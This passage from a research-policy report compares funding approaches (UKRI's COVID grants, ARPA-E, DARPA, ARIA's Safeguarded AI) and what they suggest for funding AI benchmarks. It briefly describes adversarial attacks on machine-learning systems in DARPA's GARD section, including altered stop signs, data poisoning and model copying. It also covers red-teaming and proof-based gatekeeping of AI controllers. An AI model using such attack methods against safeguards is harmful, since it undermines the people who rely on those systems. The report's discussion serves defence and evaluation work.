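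That is less reassuring than it sounds. Most proposals lose under any system, so two funders that each picked one proposal in five at random would also agree 68% of the time. But two official panels would not agree perfectly either, and the NIH data suggest that reviewers can barely rank the proposals near the top. The safest conclusion is that a long application adds little that a panel can use, at least in medical research. A proposal for a benchmark should be even easier to shorten, since a reviewer can learn most of what matters from a few sample tasks and a scoring rule.

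### What the impact evaluation compared

UKRI's whole COVID-19 programme included 1,194 awards worth £501 million, 376 of which were existing grants that researchers redirected to the pandemic. In the 2023 evaluation, also by Technopolis, Kolarz and colleagues found that papers from the programme's new awards averaged 69 citations, compared with 31 for COVID-19 papers from UKRI funding as a whole and 25 for those from all British funders.

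These groups overlap, because the UKRI total includes the programme's own papers and the British total includes both. Separating them using the published counts increases the programme's lead.

| Source of funding for COVID-19 papers | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI's COVID-19 programme | 1,866 | 69 |
| Other UKRI funding | 8,099 | 22 |
| Other British funders only | 9,344 | 19 |

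The gap is large, but fast funding is only one possible cause. The evaluators found the comparison papers by searching full texts for COVID-related words, which could include papers that only mentioned doing fieldwork during lockdown. Such papers would attract fewer citations than a vaccine trial. The programme's researchers also published many papers early in the pandemic, which gave other scientists more time to cite them.

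A few highly cited papers can raise an average a lot. If ten of the programme's papers had 4,000 citations each, the other 1,856 would average about 48. Other British organisations, including NIHR and the Wellcome charity, also helped fund 80% of the programme's papers, so UKRI can't take all the credit for them.

The redirected grants also make the comparison less clear, because the evaluators could not match 364 of them to their publications. Any COVID-19 papers from those grants count as "other UKRI funding". The figures therefore can't show whether a new rapid grant did better than an existing grant redirected to a new problem, which is the comparison an agency would most want.

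The groups also differ in more than how fast they received money. UKRI funded topical projects that reviewers had picked from a large field, so those projects could be expected to do well at any speed. A fairer test would compare applicants who scored just above the funding line with those just below it. UKRI could not easily do that, because it had run the early calls from spreadsheets and had no complete record of review scores.

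The evaluation's evidence on the speed of research is weaker. Of the 289 award holders who answered, 70% said they had produced results faster than under earlier awards, and 44% said significantly faster. They were relying on memory, and there were no records to check their answers against. Even if they were right, they had reasons to hurry besides quick funding, since they were working in a national emergency and UKRI had told them to produce usable results within 12 to 18 months. However, 78% said the short awards made it harder to achieve what they had intended.

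The estimate of value for money depends mostly on an unmeasured share of credit. The evaluators put the benefit of reopening the British economy and schools sooner at more than £1.7 trillion, then assumed that UKRI's research was responsible for 1% or 0.1% of it. Even the lower share gives £1.7 billion, about five times the cost of the new awards. The RECOVERY trial provides firmer evidence. UKRI and NIHR started it with £2.1 million, and the health service estimates that dexamethasone had saved about a million lives worldwide by March 2021.

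### Redirecting people who are already at work

Much of the programme's success depended on money that UKRI and others had spent years earlier. In the evaluators' survey, 83% of award holders said they had drawn on existing partnerships or networks, and about half had used existing facilities. The Oxford team built on more than 20 years of vaccine research. It had already tested a vaccine of the same design against MERS, a related coronavirus, so it knew the design was safe. The £2.1 million for RECOVERY paid for a trial that could recruit patients through an existing hospital research network.

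The rapid grants show that trained teams can switch to a new problem within weeks when someone pays them to, but not that such grants can create trained teams.

Redirecting an existing grant removes the competition altogether. UKRI normally takes a long time to approve a change in a project's aims, but during the pandemic it cut this to a few days or weeks. For the electricity grid group, 13 of the 20 months passed before anyone started work. If the same agency had been able to redirect a group that was already testing AI systems on, say, water networks, it could have had the grid benchmark in about seven months plus approval time, without opening a call or hiring anyone.

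When a funder redirects researchers, it loses the work they would have done instead. Few people minded this in the pandemic, but an agency that redirected its AI evaluators every time a new model came out might never get a finished test. The agency also needs to know which of its grant holders have the right skills, and a funder that has never paid for AI evaluation will have nobody to redirect. These problems are a reason to give a few groups long, stable awards, with permission to change direction agreed in advance.

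### Fast funding is not fast publishing

During the pandemic, researchers published as quickly as they applied for money, often by posting papers online before peer review. Fast Grants required its recipients to post these preprints, and the MRC expected its own to share data immediately. Quick grants are not necessarily to blame for any unreliable results, because choosing a project and checking its findings are separate steps. A funder can choose a project in two days and still have experts spend months checking the results.

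Chinnery and colleagues report that doctors were testing niclosamide, a drug for parasitic worms, as a COVID-19 treatment a year before a journal published some of the strongest evidence for trying it. Waiting for the journal would have delayed the trials by a year. In 2021, Chinnery and colleagues did not yet know whether more COVID-19 papers than usual would later fail review. The failure rate would measure how well authors and readers checked results, not how well funders chose projects.

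AI researchers usually post their work online first, so rapid grants would probably not make them publish any faster. The more likely problem with a hurried benchmark is errors in its answer key. OpenAI found flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified even after engineers had checked every problem, and the filter behind Humanity's Last Exam favoured questions with wrong official answers. Another month of reviewing the original proposals would have caught neither fault, because the tasks did not yet exist. An agency that saved five months on choosing projects could use some of that time, and some reviewers' hours, to check the finished questions.

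### How far AI progress resembles an emergency

Speed matters in both pandemic research and AI evaluation because their results can quickly lose their value. Advice on reopening schools is of little use after they have reopened, as is a test of AI systems once every leading system passes it. Fast Grants' requirement that a project be useful within six months would also suit benchmarks like ARC-AGI-3, which lasted about five months on one set-up.

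The largest difference between the pandemic and AI progress is that the pandemic emergency was temporary. UKRI's staff and reviewers worked at an exhausting pace because they believed they were helping in a crisis, and administrators said reviewers would not have accepted the same demands in normal times. AI systems have been improving quickly for years, so an agency that wants to keep up has to do it within ordinary working hours, with fewer applications, shorter forms or more staff.

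The MRC kept a slower version of its pandemic method that fits this need better. One panel began meeting every six weeks, while the MRC's ordinary panels meet three times a year. It still used written reviews from outside experts. If proposals arrive evenly through the year, the average wait for the next meeting falls from nearly nine weeks to three. That saves less time than Fast Grants did, but it doesn't require anyone to work weekends.

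The supply of good projects also differs. In April 2020, thousands of virologists had relevant skills but no money for the new work, so reviewers could find strong projects in minutes. By July, the obvious projects were gone and Fast Grants needed two weeks. In AI evaluation, a new kind of model may create another batch of obvious projects, such as testing whether old safeguards still work. Between such releases, conditions would be more like July than April, and deciding in 48 hours would be riskier and less useful.

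Governments were also unusually ready to use the results. Most of the experts the evaluators interviewed, including government scientific advisers, agreed that interest in research had risen sharply, and seven of the 15 said their organisations had set up or enlarged teams to use it. Even a timely benchmark can have no effect if officials are not ready to use its results.

UKRI's experience also shows how hard it is to decide what is urgent. It listed priority topics but did not rank them by when the answers would be needed, and it offered nearly everyone the same maximum length of award. Applicants then asked for as much time as they could get. Of the 303 awards with known dates, 45% ran for almost 18 months and 33% for almost 12. An AI agency making the same offer would probably receive 18-month proposals for tests that might last five months. It could instead ask each applicant which decision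 or model release the test must be ready for, and set the length of the award from that date.

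## Programme managers in the United States: ARPA-E and DARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) keeps control of its projects for longer than a funder of rapid grants, which can do little except wait once it has sent the money. The US Department of Defense founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its roughly 100 programme managers spend about $3 billion a year, and each can change or end a project while it is running. In 2009 the US Department of Energy opened a smaller agency on the same model, ARPA-E, with about 15 managers and about $280 million a year. The best evidence on this way of funding comes from energy research, because ARPA-E has opened its internal records to researchers and DARPA has let hardly anyone study its own.

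### From an idea to a cancelled project

ARPA-E hires a programme manager for three years, almost always because of an idea the candidate pitches at the interview. *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review by the National Academies, the main scientific advisers to the US government, describes how the manager then develops a programme. The manager first looks for "white space", a problem that companies and other funders neglect. One early manager spent six months talking to people who worked on power grids. Another took blank stares from colleagues elsewhere in the Department of Energy as a good sign. Workshops with outside experts help the manager choose a target that is ambitious but possible. The other managers then look for flaws in the plan, and the agency's director approves it or sends it back.

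The target is usually a number. For example, a 2010 programme on batteries for electric cars called for battery systems that cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when the usual cost was between $800 and $1,200 (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*).

ARPA-E then publishes a call, and applicants send a concept paper of five to seven pages. Outside experts score the papers, and the manager encourages about a fifth of the applicants to write a full proposal. Other experts score the full proposals from 1 to 5. Impact, technical merit and the team's qualifications usually count for 30% each, and the management plan for 10%. Applicants can read the reviews and send a short reply. The manager recommends which proposals to fund, and the director nearly always agrees. DARPA's managers don't use outside peer review.

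Before work starts, the manager and the team spend about 90 days negotiating milestones. They begin with the final result and work backwards to a series of yes-or-no tests, the first usually falling early in the second year. Teams tend to propose milestones they know they can reach, and the agency pushes them "to the edge, but not over". The contract allows ARPA-E to redirect a project, put it on hold or end it.

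Every quarter the team reports its results and the manager rates the project green, yellow or red. Red means the team has missed a major milestone and may not recover. The manager tries to find out why, and may lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. If a team meets its milestones too easily, the manager may make the later ones harder.

This would suit the electricity grid benchmark from the first section. A manager could set a milestone that no leading AI system diagnoses more than half of the faults, and check it every quarter. If a new model exceeded that level, the manager would know within three months and could immediately ask for harder tasks.

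The model is not especially quick to start, however. ARPA-E issued its first call in May 2009, made its first awards in October, and had completed 35 of 37 by mid-January 2010. Its director called that a record for the department, but NSF took about seven months from its AI safety call to the first day of work. Planning before the call can take even longer, up to 18 months according to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018). A newly hired manager might therefore have no team at work for two years, whereas ARC-AGI-3 went from the start of its build to saturation, on one set-up, in 14 months. A manager would have to pick a subject that outlasts several generations of AI systems and let the individual tests change within it.

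DARPA can fund research faster than ARPA-E. It accepts proposals at any time, while ARPA-E holds an open call only about every three years. Azoulay and colleagues also report that DARPA's flexible contracts let its managers fund researchers almost overnight.

### How far managers departed from the reviewers

ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but does not have to follow them, so researchers can compare the proposals managers chose with the highest-scoring ones. Goldstein and Kearney did this for 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. The proposals had an average of three reviews each.

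For each programme, the researchers set a score cutoff so that the number of proposals above it matched the number selected. The battery programme selected nine of its 74 proposals, for example, so its cutoff fell below the ninth-highest score. Of 165 finished projects from all the programmes, 55% had average scores below the cutoff. If managers had ignored the scores, the share would have been close to 69%, the proportion of all proposals that ARPA-E turned down. The managers were therefore closer to ignoring the scores than to following them. An extra point on the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, but would have raised it by 47 under a strict ranking.

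Managers also favoured proposals that divided the reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that a proposal with scores of 5, 4 and 3 was about 14 percentage points more likely to be selected than one with three 4s. That estimate becomes statistically insignificant if they leave out proposals with fewer than three reviews. A high top score helped a proposal and a low bottom score did it no clear harm, and this related pattern holds up better. The managers seem to have wanted at least one enthusiastic reviewer, as the founders of Fast Grants did.

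Proposals that reviewers described as "creative" also did better than others with the same average score. The evidence for this is weaker, because Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words. Even if none of them mattered, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one looked significant at the 1% level.

Reviewers' scores also do not measure how well a proposal would complement the others. Several managers told Goldstein and Kearney that they wanted a mix of approaches to the same target, so that one failure would not cause the whole programme to fail. A reviewer who reads only six proposals cannot judge that mix. In AI evaluation, a manager could fund a written exam, a simulated control room and a set of past faults, hoping that a new model would not make all three too easy at once.

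### How often managers changed or ended projects

*ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2017 review, reports that at least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, based on data that Goldstein and Kearney compiled. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the agency's database often missed changes to existing milestones. Budgets grew by an average of $0.2 million, on awards averaging $2.3 million, and projects ran half a year longer than planned.

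ARPA-E managers ended 25 projects early. The chapter gives the total number of finished projects as 440 in one place and 234 in another, but 234 is more plausible because the agency had started only 471 projects by then. If 234 is right, managers ended about one in nine of the finished projects early.

Risky projects cost less when a manager can stop them early. Suppose a three-year project costs $1 million a year and has a one-in-three chance of working, and the manager can tell after a year whether it will. Three such projects cost $9 million if all run to the end, but $5 million if one works and the manager stops the other two after the first year. ARPA-E's savings must have been much smaller. It stopped one project in nine, and if it did so halfway through on average, it saved only about 5% of its money.

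Managers may stop so few projects partly because failing projects often recover. A project with a red rating had a 34% chance of a better rating in the next quarter. Some projects went through several red quarters in a row and still ran their full term, so stopping every project after two red ratings would have ended a few worth keeping.

In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that managers responded more strongly to poor performance than to good performance when they changed projects. Projects that had their time or money cut also produced fewer early results than other projects that ended up the same size. Goldstein and Kearney take this as a sign that active management limits risk. The weaker results fit their view that managers cut the right projects, but the cuts themselves could also have disrupted the work.

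### Whether the managers' choices did as well

Goldstein and Kearney (2024) compared projects that scored below the line with those above it, allowing for programme, award size and organisation type. The table gives their estimates by average score, with rough 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors.

| Result by the end of 2015 | Share of all projects | Difference for low-scoring projects, in points | Rough range |
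|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −6 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 | −20 to +25 |
| A step towards the market, such as private funding | 32% | +3 | −14 to +20 |
| Any of the three | 75% | +4 | −10 to +18 |

The low-scoring projects did about as well on average as the high-scoring ones, but the ranges are wide enough that either group could have done considerably better. When Goldstein and Kearney ranked proposals by their lowest score instead, projects below the cutoff were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

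Equal results could mean that the managers saw merit the reviewers missed, or that scores predict little about results among proposals that are all fairly good, as the NIH data also suggest. Either explanation would count against funding strictly by score, but only the first is a reason to put one person in charge. Deciding between them would require knowing what became of the high-scoring proposals that managers rejected, and Goldstein and Kearney had no data on those.

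*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) did follow some rejected applicants. It compared 25 young companies that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with promising applicants the agency had turned down and with other clean-energy startups, 1,287 companies in all. The ARPA-E companies later filed patents at about twice the rate of similar firms. The study also measured business success by the venture capital companies raised, whether they survived, and whether they were bought or went public. On these measures, the ARPA-E companies did better than the rejected applicants but no better than comparable startups that had not applied.

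The patent result is clearer, but ARPA-E encourages its teams to file patents, and managers may have picked companies that were about to file anyway. The business result is uncertain because the sample has only 25 companies. The estimate for venture capital is compatible with anything from 30% less than similar firms raised to five times as much. According to Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone*, an agency spokesperson objected that the study had left out startups that grew out of university projects.

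Much of this evidence also comes from the same few people. Goldstein and Kearney were consultants to the National Academies' review, Azoulay and Fuchs sat on its committee, and Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded. It is somewhat reassuring that the findings are not especially flattering to the agency.

### What the model needs

Azoulay and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits only some kinds of research. One condition is that the agency can break its mission down into measurable goals. They doubt the model would suit the American programme to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, because nobody can measure how much of the brain scientists understand. The goal "understand what AI systems can do" would fail for the same reason. A better goal would be to build a test whose scores predict how well a system handles faults in a real control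 room, because a manager can check the prediction.

The technology should also be young. Azoulay and colleagues describe progress in a technology as an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the easy gains run out. They think the ARPA model works best near the bottom of the curve, where an idea exists but few people have worked on it. New kinds of evaluation fit this well. DARPA's AIQ programme, for example, looks for ways to predict AI capabilities. Writing another thousand questions for an established exam does not fit, and an ordinary contract would probably buy them more cheaply.

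The last condition is that some obstacle keeps private firms from finishing the work. In energy, a new battery needs a lot of capital and must compete immediately with a cheap existing product. The obstacle is smaller in AI evaluation because developers readily adopt benchmarks that make their systems look good, though it is greater for tests that might embarrass them.

Azoulay and colleagues also suspect that the parts of the model depend on each other. A manager who picks risky projects needs the power to stop them, and both powers are of little use without a talented manager. They offer this as an untested hypothesis, but NSF's experience gives it some support. According to the Good Science Project, a newsletter on research policy, NSF staff spent only about 0.6% of the agency's budget on small grants without outside review, although the rules allowed 5%. ARPA-E's managers had similar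 freedom and used it for half of their projects. They also had fixed terms, colleagues who expected them to take risks, and no career at the agency to protect.

Hiring may be the hardest condition to meet in AI. ARPA-E can hire outside the normal civil service rules, but in 2016 the law capped a manager's pay, including bonuses, at $205,700. AI companies pay experienced engineers far more. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, which follows the same model, has to recruit from the same pool.

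### GARD: four years of testing for deception

DARPA has also used programme managers for AI evaluation. In February 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme on defending machine-learning systems from inputs designed to fool them (DARPA, 2019). Its standard example was a slightly altered stop sign that a person would still recognise but a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit.

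Fourteen months later, Intel (2020) announced that it and the Georgia Institute of Technology would lead one of the teams on a four-year contract. The work may have started a little before the announcement, but DARPA was still hardly quicker than the standard grant in the grid example, which took 13 months.

By the end of 2021 the programme had produced a set of shared test tools. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a testbed on which researchers can run their defences against known attacks and change the scenario to see whether they still work. Armory relies on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an older software library that GARD set out to improve. The library covers four kinds of attack: misleading a model with altered inputs, corrupting its training data, copying the model, and working out what data it learned from. ExecutiveGov (2021), a news site on US government business, also mentions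 a public benchmark dataset of physical patches that mislead image-recognition software.

Shared tools like these deal with a common weakness in evaluation. A team testing its own defence tends to unintentionally choose attacks that the defence can stop. If everyone uses the same testbed, the results are easier to compare and trust.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when GARD had a little over a year left. In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that DARPA had handed the programme's results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. By then, much of the worry about AI security had moved from image classifiers to language models and prompts that bypass their safeguards. DARPA's own summary, *GARD*, still describes the problem as tiny changes to an input that make a classifier give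 the wrong answer.

Whether the tools still fitted therefore depends on the system. Altered signs and printed patches were as relevant in 2024 as in 2019 to the image-recognition software that the armed forces use. The patch dataset was no use for chatbots. The toolbox's four kinds of attack all have counterparts in language models, but researchers would have needed new scenarios and new measures of success. Armory was probably the most durable of the tools, because users can change what it tests.

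In principle, GARD's manager could have moved some of the teams to language models in 2023. Those teams would have had to drop image recognition, which DARPA's main customer still needed, for a subject in which they had less experience. A programme manager can change course quickly, but the needs of a specific customer can be a good reason not to.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023 and held the final two years later at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Teams built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs, so they knew what there was to find. Teams earned points for showing that a flaw was real and more points for a repair that worked. Quick and accurate answers scored higher.

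The finalists competed for $8.5 million. According to Daily Security Review's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, they found 77% of the flaws and repaired 61%, or about four in five of those they found.

Those percentages are for the seven finalists combined, counting a flaw as found if any one of them found it. A single system could have done much worse. If seven systems each independently found only 20% of the flaws, together they would find 79%. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, so the figures are a better measure of progress within the contest than of how safe any real program would be.

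The contest was clearly better than GARD at keeping an evaluation current. DARPA fixed the aim and the scoring, but teams could use newer AI models as they came out. The final therefore measured what AI could do in 2025, although DARPA had designed the contest two years earlier. Hiding the flaws also limited contamination, because nobody could train a model on them before the final. That protection ends once the organisers publish the tasks, so they have to plant new flaws for each contest.

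The finalists also agreed to release their systems as open-source software so that others could use and improve them. GARD's test tools were public too, but they served people who build or test machine-learning models, while anyone who maintains a program can try the contest's systems. The volunteers who run many open-source projects still need time to check the repairs these systems propose.

### One person's judgement, thin records and famous successes

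The most common objection is that so much depends on one person. Azoulay and colleagues accept this, and add that a failed programme need not hurt a manager who is leaving anyway. ARPA-E's records show that managers differ widely in how closely they follow review scores. In some programmes about 30% of the chosen projects had scored below the cutoff, and in others as many as 91%. The agency also finds managers mainly by word of mouth, and 29 of the 32 the National Academies examined were men, so the judgements may come from a narrow group.

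Defenders reply that managers act less independently than they seem to. Gerbi (2023) argues in *Building a Culture of Risk Taking* that fixed terms remove the competition for promotion, which makes colleagues more willing to challenge each other's ideas honestly. ARPA-E's managers also see the reviewers' comments and the applicants' replies. And 70% of projects changed managers partway through, with no sign of harm. This is decent evidence that a project can survive losing its manager, but much weaker evidence about the choice of subject, which one person makes before any project exists.

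The prospect of a job in industry creates a stronger conflict of interest in AI evaluation than in energy research. Of the 16 managers who had left ARPA-E by the time of the review, five had gone to work in industry. An official who commissions tests of AI systems might reasonably hope for a job at one of the companies that make them. When a manager has a conflict over a particular proposal, ARPA-E gives the decision to a colleague, but such a rule cannot easily cover a future employer who is not yet known.

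Thin records are a more practical problem. Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers, the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whom DARPA had ever allowed into its internal archives. DARPA's managers do not ask for outside peer review, so there are no scores to compare with their choices. ARPA-E keeps scores, but its database does not record why a manager changed a milestone, so nobody can check whether the change was wise. Both gaps would be easy to fill. DARPA could collect reviews without having to follow them, as ARPA-E does, and ARPA-E's managers could explain each milestone change in a sentence, which would take a few minutes.

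The best-known case for the model rests on DARPA's successes, such as the internet and satellite navigation, but people rarely list the failures from the same years. As the model's defenders point out, one great success can outweigh hundreds of failures, but this also makes the model hard to judge. Suppose that each project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the world. An agency that had funded 500 projects, as ARPA-E had by late 2016, would still have a 61% chance of having no such success, however well it was run. The National Academies concluded in 2017 that ARPA-E showed signs of progress but was too young to be expected to have met its goals.

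A better battery may take decades to change the energy system, but a benchmark's makers know within a year or two whether leading systems have saturated it, whether its answers were right and whether anyone used it. An agency funding AI evaluation could therefore compare managers on those results while they were still in their jobs. It could also assign proposals at random to a manager or an ordinary panel, and compare the two methods fairly before the manager's three-year term ended.

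## A programme changed midway: the UK's Safeguarded AI

The British programme Safeguarded AI changed direction when AI models improved faster than its director expected, whereas DARPA's GARD programme kept to its original subject after ChatGPT appeared. Safeguarded AI belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder that Parliament set up to back high-risk research. ARIA's programme directors have powers like those of DARPA's programme managers. Safeguarded AI has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. In autumn 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's largest award, worth £18 million, shortly before applications were due.

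### Proofs instead of samples

The programme began with a criticism of AI evaluation. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding plan, describes how an evaluator asks a model a finite set of questions, estimates how often it answers unsafely, and approves it if the rate is low enough. An unsafe answer reveals a problem, but finding none gives little confidence about untested questions. David Dalrymple, the software engineer who wrote the plan and became the programme's first manager, made a similar criticism of red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke unsafe behaviour, because they can't try everything either.

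Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that, for every starting condition engineers consider plausible, the probability of an unsafe outcome would stay at or below the maximum acceptable level. There may be infinitely many such conditions.

One of Dalrymple's examples sets the limit *p* at 1 in 10,000 for the chance that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Testers would need about 30,000 harmless runs in a row to support that limit with 95% confidence, because 0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is about 0.05. Their result would apply only to conditions like the ones they sampled. It would also not meet his standard, which applies to each condition separately, because a power-grid controller that fails in one rare kind of storm may still have a tiny average risk.

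In the proposed system, called a gatekeeper, AI models would help engineers write a mathematical model of, say, a power grid, along with rules for what counts as safe, and people would check both. Another AI system would learn to run the grid and search for a proof that its decisions follow the rules. A small, trusted program would then check the proof, and the system could go into use only if the proof passed. Nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof, because a wrong proof would fail the check.

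The mathematical model is the weak point, because the proof doesn't cover anything the engineers leave out of it, such as a type of storm. ARIA therefore looked for uses where scientists already understand the system well and can predict it, which rules out much of what people do with chatbots. Such a guarantee could replace some tests of an AI system that runs a power grid, but not a general benchmark like Humanity's Last Exam.

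### Three areas, three objections

Dalrymple expected critics to object that nobody can define safety precisely for the real world, that a system with guarantees would cost too much to compete, and that nobody would use it. He set up a separate technical area to answer each objection.

| Area | What it would produce | Planned budget |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding, later renamed Tooling | A language for describing real systems and safety rules, and software to check proofs | Up to about £26 million, the rest of the £59 million |
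| Machine learning | AI that helps write the models, finds proofs and learns to control equipment | £1 million for planning, then £18 million for one organisation |
| Applications | Working examples in areas such as electricity, transport and medicine | £5.4 million, then £8.4 million |

The tooling money included up to £3.5 million for mathematical theory in the first year (Innovate UK KTN, *Safeguarded AI*) and £3.4 million for research on how society should govern such systems (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*).

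The programme also paid for ordinary AI evaluation. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the August call for the applications area, ARIA asked roughly ten teams to write series of test problems, from simple to complex, and to design ways of measuring how well AI systems solved them. ARIA planned to use the problems and measures as benchmarks for the whole programme, including the machine-learning organisation.

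### Two conversations

ARIA left the machine-learning award until late. In April 2025, over a year after the plan came out, it offered planning grants to up to five teams (*Safeguarded AI*, 2025). It opened the £18 million competition on 25 June, with a deadline of 1 October. The winner, a British non-profit, would have started work at the beginning of 2026 and had two years to finish.

Dalrymple explained the cancellation in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems on long tasks, showed the same trend. He now expected that many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would "come online soon by default".

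Dalrymple told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose no winner. The technology chief replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the idea in a call. ARIA published the interview on 28 November without dating either conversation. Both took place before applications closed, so they were probably in September.

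Dalrymple admitted that he had not thought of stopping so close to the deadline until his colleague suggested it. NSF's staff similarly left much of their power to make quick grants unused. A manager who is allowed to change course may still need a colleague's suggestion, or a fixed date for reviewing the plan, to consider doing so.

The reasoning resembles the earlier calculation of a benchmark's useful life. Suppose the new organisation would have needed until mid-2027 to build useful tools. If AI companies would have reached the same point in 2030, the £18 million would have bought a three-year lead. If they get there by the end of 2027, the lead would have been six months. A project can therefore lose most of its expected value when forecasts of AI progress speed up, even if the team would have done everything it promised.

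How well this applies depends on the ability in question. The organisation was to work on four things: modelling real systems, reasoning consistently from those models, checking that a plan is safe, and training controllers with a safer backup to take over if a check fails. Commercial models were already getting good at proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity projects, cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 programming tasks in which the AI had to write code and prove it correct. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny and 27% of those in Lean, and newer models almost certainly do better.

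There is less evidence for the other abilities. The benchmark gave the models a precise specification, but someone modelling a power grid has to work out what the specification should be. The METR graph that ARIA printed with the interview showed progress on software research and development, so it is only indirect evidence about modelling a grid or controlling it safely.

### From power grids to software

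ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling. Ammann writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA had committed the whole tooling budget by May 2026. The tools are now meant for a wider range of jobs, such as checking software and chips, and ARIA will publish them as open source. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will also use them as training tasks, which would make the next models better at using the tools.

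Ammann's second reason for the change is more political. Dalrymple had hoped that the programme would help governments and companies agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with guarantees. A later version of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) includes a simplified game-theory model of this, based on his own estimates. It assumes people currently believe that safe systems would take 30 years to develop and earn 3% of what unrestricted AI could, which gives nobody a reason to wait. A successful programme might change those beliefs to 13 years and 6%, and then each player would gain by cooperating as long as the others did too.

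Ammann now thinks such an agreement is unlikely to come in time, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead. ARIA dropped one organisation because of faster AI progress, but the doubt about an agreement changed the purpose of the whole programme.

ARIA then also changed the applications area. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had originally assumed that companies might not make dangerous models openly available, which would have left room for a safer way of using them. ARIA decided that events had disproved this, dropped the planned second phase of applications in areas like energy and medicine, and turned to cybersecurity.

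This reversed a choice from 2024, when ARIA had left verified software out of the applications call because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. DARPA's HACMS programme had already shown years earlier that verified software could withstand determined attacks, even on a helicopter with people on board. In 2026, ARIA argued that AI had made attacks cheaper and proofs faster, so verification had become more urgent and could work on a larger scale.

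ARIA estimates that formally verifying seL4, a small core for operating systems, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or some 340 lines per person-year. At that pace, a team of four would verify about 1,700 lines in 15 months. ARIA wants finished security components that people can use in practice, so its plan depends on AI raising that rate many times over.

The cybersecurity call offered £20 million and limited proposals to five pages. It opened on 20 May 2026 with a first deadline of 1 July, though teams that wanted to build components could still apply after that. ARIA planned to give applicants its first decisions by 31 July and start the first projects on 1 September. That schedule gives a funding latency of about three and a half months, compared with 13 months for the grid group's standard grant, although the grid figure includes three months of hiring.

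The work runs in eight-week rounds. Teams build and verify a component for six weeks, a separate red team attacks it for one week, and in the last week the builders choose a new target with ARIA's approval. A 15-month project could therefore change its target seven times, with short breaks between some rounds. This schedule would suit AI evaluation well, because a benchmark team could test the newest models every eight weeks and replace any tasks that had become too easy, while outside experts looked for errors in the answers.

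The programme began by criticising red-teaming, but it now includes a red team that will cost £2 million to £3 million. Proofs reduce the need for testing but do not remove it, because a proof shows only that software meets its specification. ARIA accepts that the specification may be incomplete or overlook a real method of attack, and people who attack the finished system can find such gaps.

### A new manager

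Dalrymple handed the programme over to Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years in charge, and became its technical adviser. ARIA (2026) argues that fixed terms push programme managers to cut projects that aren't working and spend more on promising ones. Dalrymple had made the largest cut months before the handover.

Ammann had taken part in the decision, so the programme lost little knowledge in the handover but did not get an independent second opinion. ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, led HACMS at DARPA. She knows the programme's new subject unusually well, though she may also be more inclined than most people to believe in it.

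### What the change cost

ARIA's June call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required applicants for the £18 million competition to write 30 to 50 pages and show that other funders had pledged at least £3.6 million. ARIA also asked how they would set up the board, protect the organisation's secrets and recruit a chief executive, and preferred them to include letters from people who had agreed to join. Serious applicants must have done most of this work by the time ARIA cancelled the competition.

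The planning grants covered some of it. If five teams each had one or two people working for three and a half months, they spent 18 to 35 person-months in total, for up to £1 million. Applicants without a grant received nothing. ARIA had warned in April that it might fund no one, but an applicant would have taken that to mean that the proposals might be too weak, not that ARIA might never read them.

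Reading the applications could have been useful. ARIA had asked applicants to predict how their results would develop over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI, and how they would use AI to speed up their own research. Some may have planned work that would benefit from better models instead of competing with them. These answers bore directly on ARIA's decision, but it stopped the competition without seeing them. Stopping then saved reviewers' time and spared applicants false hope, which is a fair argument if Dalrymple was already nearly certain.

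Other parts of the programme had relied on the cancelled organisation. It was supposed to approve the tooling teams' requirements by May 2026 and take over their code in 2027. Ammann's open questions include how to maintain the tools after the programme ends.

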